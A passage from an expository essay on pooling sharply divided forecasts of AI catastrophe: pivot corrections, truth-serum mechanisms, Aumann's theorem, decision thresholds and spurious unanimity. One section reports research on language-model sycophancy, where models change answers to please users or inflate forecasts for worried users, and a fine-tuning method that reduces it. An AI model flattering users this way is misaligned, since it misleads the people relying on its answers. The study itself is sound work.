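Rilling proves that, under this model, the neutral pivot is the largest correction of its kind that does not increase a large group's expected squared error, whatever p and w are. The neutral pivot beat the mean in all 12 experimental datasets and was the best of seven methods in eight of them. It cut the typical error from 0.319 to 0.238 on the easiest general-knowledge questions, but only from 0.434 to 0.431 on one round of college basketball games.

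Lehmann sees the same pattern in Palley and Soll's studies, where the benefit shrank as the tasks became less like the model. Wang and colleagues found that the minimal pivot did well on some of their 14 datasets but not consistently. A more specific reason for caution with AI risk is that, in Palley and Soll's coin experiments, the minimal pivot helped less when a coin's true chance of heads was close to 0 or 1.

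For the two camps, pivoting depends entirely on how well each side judges the panel. With equal numbers of skeptics and concerned forecasters, the mean is 10.06%, and the pivots are:

| What people predict | g | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone predicts the panel's mean correctly | 10.06% | 10.06% | 10.06% |
| Skeptics predict it correctly; the concerned group expects 20% | 15.03% | 5.09% | 0.12% |
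| The concerned group predicts it correctly; skeptics expect 0.12% | 5.09% | 15.03% | 20% |

When one camp predicts the mean forecast correctly and the other assumes that everyone agrees with it, the neutral pivot returns exactly the first camp's forecast. This would be reasonable if people who can predict others' views on AI also tend to know more about AI. But the first camp may simply have read more of the other's essays. If both camps had read each other's essays and could predict the mean correctly, the correction would be zero.

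Pivoting can also give negative probabilities for small risks. If a panel's mean is 2% and its members had expected the mean to be 3.5%, the neutral pivot is −1%. Rilling replaces negative values with zero, but no later evidence could change a forecast of zero.

### Do truth serums make people honest?

Many of the mechanisms that Lehmann reviews have a truthful equilibrium in theory, but he concludes that their use "cannot be recommended *yet*", because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak. He mainly blames complexity. If people don't understand how their answers affect their pay, the formula can't change what they do, and researchers can't test it properly.

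Most experiments with the Bayesian truth serum didn't explain the formula to participants. The researchers just told them that honest answers would earn the most, which Lehmann calls the intimidation method. It often works. In one experiment, people asked how much of their earnings they would hypothetically donate said 77%, while people who actually had to donate gave 44%. A third group, who were told that honesty would pay, said 47%. But this is evidence about the effect of the announcement. The announcement may be false, and experienced forecasters might well notice, because honest answers earn the most only if the formula's assumptions hold and everyone else is honest.

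Evidence about the mechanisms is mixed. In one experiment with repeated rounds, players paid according to how their reports matched other people's soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while players paid a flat fee were more honest. A study of peer betting, in which people bet on other people's answers, was more encouraging. The researchers explained the payments in full, and participants did more unpaid work to gather evidence than those paid a flat fee, though less than those who bet on the truth.

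Bayesian truth serum did badly in the test that most resembles forecasting for 2100. In a 2019 study of long-term energy prices, it gave high scores to experts who expected Australian oil prices to rise by 11–25% or by more than 50%, but a negative score to anyone who expected a rise in between. Lehmann takes this as a sign that the experts did not meet the method's assumptions.

Choice-matching, which is easier to explain, asks each person the unverifiable question and another one that researchers can score. Her pay depends partly on her own score and partly on the scores of people who gave the same answer to the unverifiable question. For AI, organizers could pair the forecast for 2100 with a question about 2030. If a skeptic pretended to be worried, her pay would depend partly on the scores of worried people, whose forecasts for 2030 she expects to be worse than other skeptics'.

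This approach requires the two answers to be correlated. In a survey that paired solar panels with reforestation, only 54% of people thought that those willing to pay for one would also tend to be willing to pay for the other, and up to 25% thought the opposite. AI forecasters have the same problem with economic growth, which some of the 2023 debaters saw as a warning sign and others found reassuring.

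Lehmann argues that all these methods should be compared with simply asking people, which mostly works well. There is also little reason to suspect either camp of lying about AI risk. A perfect truth serum might lead both camps to work more carefully, but their honest forecasts could still be 0.12% and 20%.

### Tests with language models

Language models can answer thousands of questions without fatigue, so they avoid some of the practical problems. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, studied the surprisingly popular rule with models as the respondents. They estimated the models' predictions of each other's answers from how often those answers had coincided on many other questions, rather than asking the models for predictions. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

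Ai and colleagues prove that, in their setting, majority voting favors the correct answer at least as strongly on average as the surprisingly popular rule does. They suggest this is because models have less of the systematic bias the rule was designed to correct. Shuffling the answer labels until each is equally likely to be correct may also contribute, because it removes any shared starting point like the one that misled the art professionals. "Catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" are not interchangeable labels, so the result may not apply to AI risk.

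*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses related methods to evaluate and train language models. It calls the assumption of a common prior the biggest barrier to practical use, and proves that a large and diverse enough pool can preserve the incentive for honesty even when priors differ. A pool of two camps, or of a few models trained on similar text, may not be diverse enough.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum to train a language model not to change its answers to please users. For each true-or-false question, they sampled a group of answers from the model, each with a prediction of how the group would answer, and used the truth serum score as the training reward. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80%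 to 93%, although it was not given the correct answers during training. When they left out the prediction term, the improvement disappeared.

The common prior is much easier to defend here, because every respondent is a copy of the same model reading the same prompt. But Mytsyk and colleagues note that the method targets the model's beliefs, which may be wrong. It might stop one of AIRO's models from inflating its forecast for a worried user, but it could not show whether one model's honest forecast of a 1.5% risk of catastrophe by 2050 is closer to the truth than another's 7.5%.

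## Whether to report a single number

Even if everyone answers honestly, someone still has to decide what to tell a government that asks about the risk. The answer could be one pooled figure, a figure for each camp, a range with no average, or no probability at all, and each option has defenders.

### One pooled figure

The Forecasting Research Institute gives AIRO a single headline number, and the best argument for this is that people seem to need one to make decisions. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) makes a case for mathematicians working on AI safety with a simple calculation: if they could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. Without numbers, nobody could compare this with other ways of saving lives. Officials who receive no pooled figure may also make up their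 own, less carefully than a forecasting institute would.

However, the eight million figure depends on how far the risk falls, and we can't learn that from a pooled forecast of its present level. If the risk is 20%, the mathematicians need to remove only one two-hundredth of it. If it is 0.12%, they need to remove five sixths of it, which would be an extraordinary achievement.

A single probability also can't show disagreement. The two camps' mean of 10.06% looks the same as the forecast of a panel whose members all say 10.06%, but a government might want to treat the two cases differently. With the divided panel, research that showed which camp was right would move the forecast to 0.12% or 20%, so the research could be worth a lot of money.

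### One figure for each camp

The institute reported the forecasts from its 2023 debate separately for each camp, so readers can see the disagreement and decide how much weight to give each side. This suited a debate between people chosen for their opposing views, whose final forecasts did not overlap.

But reporting separate medians for the AI experts and superforecasters in the XPT would hide most of the disagreement. The two groups' forecasts overlap heavily. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The superforecasters also disagreed among themselves far more than the two medians suggest. In the tournament's published data, the highest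 of their 88 forecasts is about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, while the medians of the two groups differ by a factor of only eight.

The gap between the groups also depends on the date. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction from AI was about 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. Over the same dates, the difference between the medians grew from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points. A report that gives one figure per group has to choose a date, and that choice affects how divided the groups appear.

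### A range with no average

*Dissolving AI Risk* argues for showing the whole distribution, because "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. On Bates's chart of possible risk levels, the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. With a range, policymakers can also see that the estimate could change a lot.

A range that accurately reflects the disagreement may be too wide to use. The XPT's forecasts of AI extinction varied so widely that almost any policy would be sensible at some probability within their range.

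A government that refuses to average the forecasts still has to act as if it had a number. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a $100 trillion loss, and the government turns down a $4 trillion precaution that would certainly prevent it. If the government cares only about expected cost, it is treating the risk as lower than 4%, whatever it publishes.

### No probability at all

Some people decline to give a number, which leaves their view out of every pool and range. Narayanan and Kapoor defend declining when the number would inform public policy, though they don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. They see three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with the accidents of similar drivers, but extinction caused by AI has no precedents. The second is to rely on a theory, as astronomers use physics to extrapolate from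 thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and government. That leaves personal judgment, which people usually trust because of the forecaster's track record.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record is almost no evidence of skill with very small probabilities. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a second knows it too but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first will have the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

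These huge numbers depend on the setup, in which only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1% and the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, a rough calculation suggests that about a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. But those questions would be about ordinary rare events, and skill at forecasting them might not carry over to AI.

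Their other argument, a political one, is that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models openly, it owes them an explanation, and "the forecasters' median was 3%" does not explain the restriction.

Others doubt that the numbers improve the discussion. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, questions whether exchanging such estimates is a good way to start conversations about regulating AI. He describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to what kind of machine would supply it. Even with a perfect forecast, the company would not have foreseen laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the correct total for AI risk still wouldn't know which disaster to prepare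 for. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, compares numerical forecasts of doom to 1970s computer models that predicted environmental collapse from overpopulation, and says that computers give such predictions "illusory objectivity".

But a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that uncertainty also means the risk could be high. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. That is itself a judgment about probabilities, without figures. The reader suggested also checking whether policies would help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, but someone who thinks doing too little is as bad as restricting too much need not accept that.

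### What lasting disagreement implies

The case for a single figure is strongest if the camps disagree because they have different information. Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that people with the same prior can't hold different probabilities for an event once those probabilities are common knowledge.

What is common knowledge between Ada and Ben leaves a set of situations possible. Ada's private information narrows this set to one part of it, but if it is common knowledge that she says 30%, she must say 30% whichever part that is. Her probability across the whole set is an average of her probabilities for the parts, so it is also 30%. The same reasoning applies to Ben, and because he has the same prior over the same set, he must say 30% too.

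Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree if those probabilities are not common knowledge. In Aumann's example, retold here with cards, someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ada and Ben each give the probability that it is either the 1 or the 4. Ada learns only whether the card is in the lower pair or the higher pair, and Ben learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Ada says 1/2 and Ben says 1/3, and each can work out what the other will say. But their probabilities are not common knowledge, because as far as Ben knows, the card could be the 3, and then Ada would not know whether Ben's probability was 1/3 or 1.

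If Ben now announces his 1/3, everyone knows the card isn't the 4. If the card were in the higher pair, Ada would then drop to zero. She instead says 1/2 again, so Ben learns that the card is the 1 or the 2 and also moves to 1/2.

The skeptics and the concerned group knew each other's forecasts after their debate and still disagreed, so at least one of the theorem's premises must fail for them. Their priors may differ, or someone may not be updating correctly. Aumann thought that real disagreements between people who respect each other might count against common priors, but he did not consider this conclusive, because each may think the other is systematically biased. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) finds further assumptions in the proof, including common knowledge that everyone updates by Bayes' rule. So a skeptic could keep disagreeing with people who share her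 prior merely because she doubts that they update this way.

The best report depends on why the camps disagree. Aumann wrote that reconciling probabilities makes sense as an indirect exchange of information, but not if people have "innate" differences in their priors. If the camps had already learned all they could from each other, a pooled figure would only be a compromise between their starting points, and reporting both figures would be more informative. If one camp is biased, the best report would be the other camp's forecast alone, but Aumann's theorem can't identify the biased camp.

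### Finding where people disagree

It is sometimes possible to locate a disagreement without resolving it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists how fast the US economy would grow by 2030, both overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The economists also gave the probability of each scenario and a range for growth. The researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios, fitted a distribution to each person's answers, and split the total variance of the growth forecasts into four parts:

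| Source of variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |

Almost all the disagreement was about what AI would do to the economy rather than how fast AI would progress. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about the AI and not about the economics. The economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts was about five times as large as their disagreement with each other.

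The 0.3% is small partly because these economists expect AI to have modest effects. Their median growth forecasts for the three scenarios were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 20% chance and another gives it 6.7%, the upper and lower quartiles. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by about 0.1 points. If they both expected it to raise growth to 30%, the same disagreement would separate their forecasts by more than 3.5 points. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have imagined different AI systems when they read the same scenario, which would make a disagreement about AI look like one about economics.

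The two camps' forecasts of catastrophe can be split in a similar way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the skeptics give very powerful AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 0.4% chance of then causing a catastrophe, while the concerned group says 80% and 25%. Multiplying each pair gives forecasts of 0.12% and 20%. If the skeptics came to accept the 80%, their forecast would rise only to 0.32%. Research on the effects of powerful AI would then be more useful than research on when it will arrive, but the split wouldn't show whether 0.4% or 25% is closer to the truth. The real camps may disagree more about timing than these numbers suggest, because their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer than those for 2100.

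### When the choice changes a decision

A risk researcher whom the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes in his newsletter advises people to work out their decision thresholds first, because the probability matters only for particular decisions. If a precaution costs C and would certainly prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above C/L. Suppose the loss is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. Whether to take the precaution then depends on its cost and on whose figure the government uses:

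| Cost of precaution | Break-even probability | Skeptics (0.12%) | Log-odds pool (1.7%) | Mean (10.06%) | Concerned (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 trillion | 0.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 1% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $4 trillion | 4% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| $15 trillion | 15% | No | No | No | Yes |
| $25 trillion | 25% | No | No | No | No |

The choice between the two pools matters only when the precaution costs between $1.7 trillion and about $10 trillion. If it costs less than $0.12 trillion, even the skeptics' forecast justifies it, and the government needs no pooled figure. A less effective precaution has a higher break-even probability. If the $4 trillion precaution prevented only a quarter of catastrophes, the break-even probability would be 16%, and neither pool would justify it.

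### If each camp has an equal chance of being right

Suppose the government thinks one of the two forecasts is right and gives each a 50% chance. Without the precaution, its expected loss is $0.12 trillion if the skeptics are right and $20 trillion if the concerned group is. The average is $10.06 trillion, the same loss that the mean probability implies. If the government relied on the log-odds pool, it would estimate the loss at $1.7 trillion and refuse to pay $4 trillion for the precaution, although by its own assumptions the precaution would save it a net $6.06 trillion on average.

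The mean is unavoidable here because expected losses are proportional to probability. For this reason, *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that probabilities, rather than log-odds, are the right scale for decisions.

A government can reject the assumption that the two camps are equally likely to be right. If it gives the concerned group a probability w of being right, the $4 trillion precaution is worth taking when w is above 19.5%, so the government only has to decide whether w is above that threshold. It could also assume that neither camp has the right number and treat both forecasts as evidence about the risk. It may then use the log-odds pool, but it needs a reason to think that the evidence supports the pool's estimate of 1.7%.

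A government could also decline to weight the camps. If it always prepares for the worst forecast, it would act as if the risk were 20% and pay up to $20 trillion. If it wants to limit its regret instead, it would choose the option whose worst mistake is smaller. Skipping the $4 trillion precaution would leave it $16 trillion worse off in expectation if the concerned group is right, while taking the precaution would waste $3.88 trillion if the skeptics are right, so it should pay. The two mistakes are equally bad when the precaution costs $10.06 trillion, so this rule leads to the same decisions as the mean without assuming that the camps are equally likely to be right.

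### Agreeing on an action for conflicting reasons

Support from both camps can be misleading, so a government can't always avoid the dispute by choosing policies that both support. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so each wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five sixths. They can't both be right. If each gives himself a 90% chance, their average belief is that each has a 50% chance, and the duel is worth −2 to each of them.

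Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses "spurious unanimity" for cases where people agree on what to do only because their disagreements about facts and values cancel out. Their reasons conflict, so an observer who wants to respect those reasons can't treat the agreement itself as a reason to act. The agreement doesn't show that the action is wrong, either.

The same thing could happen with a pause in AI development. In this invented example, one person wants to stop AI for good and expects a pause to become permanent. A short pause would be worse than none in this person's view, because it would calm the public and change nothing. Another wants powerful AI soon and expects a short pause that makes it safer:

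| | Wants AI stopped | Wants AI soon |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a permanent pause | 1 | −5 |
| Value of a short pause | −1 | 1 |
| Believed chance that the pause is permanent | 80% | 10% |
| Expected value, using own belief | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Expected value, using the average belief of 45% | −0.1 | −1.7 |

Both people support the pause, but at least one of them must be badly wrong about how long it will last. If the average of their beliefs is right, both would be better off without the pause.

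Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that unanimous support in such cases should count only if a single belief, shared by everyone, could justify the action for each of them. The pause fails this test because the first person should support it only if the chance of permanence is above 50%, and the second only if it is below 17%. The $0.1 trillion precaution passes because anyone who accepts its costs and benefits should want it at any probability from 0.12% to 20%.

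Gilboa and colleagues (2004) require society to follow unanimous judgments only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. They prove that society's probability must then be a weighted mean of individual probabilities, and its values a weighted sum of individual values. This is another argument for the linear pool, but it doesn't determine the weights or, without further conditions, rule out negative ones.

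Reporting ranges instead of single probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a rule based on unanimous choices can be incompatible with respecting everyone's tastes, even when everyone starts from the same set of probabilities.

Agreement about a probability can also be misleading. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects to the condition in the 2004 theorem because people may agree on a probability only because they have different private information. In an example from Mongin, 10% of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks both for the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. Anyone who drew a white ball says 10%, because the other person would have to draw white too. Anyone who drew a black ball says 90%. If both say 10%,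 both drew white, so the number is two and the event is certain, although every average of their forecasts is 10%.

Mongin notes that the problem disappears in this case if the two tell each other their probabilities, because each can then infer what the other drew. The skeptics and the concerned group have already compared forecasts, so conflicting reasons are probably a bigger danger for them than undisclosed evidence.
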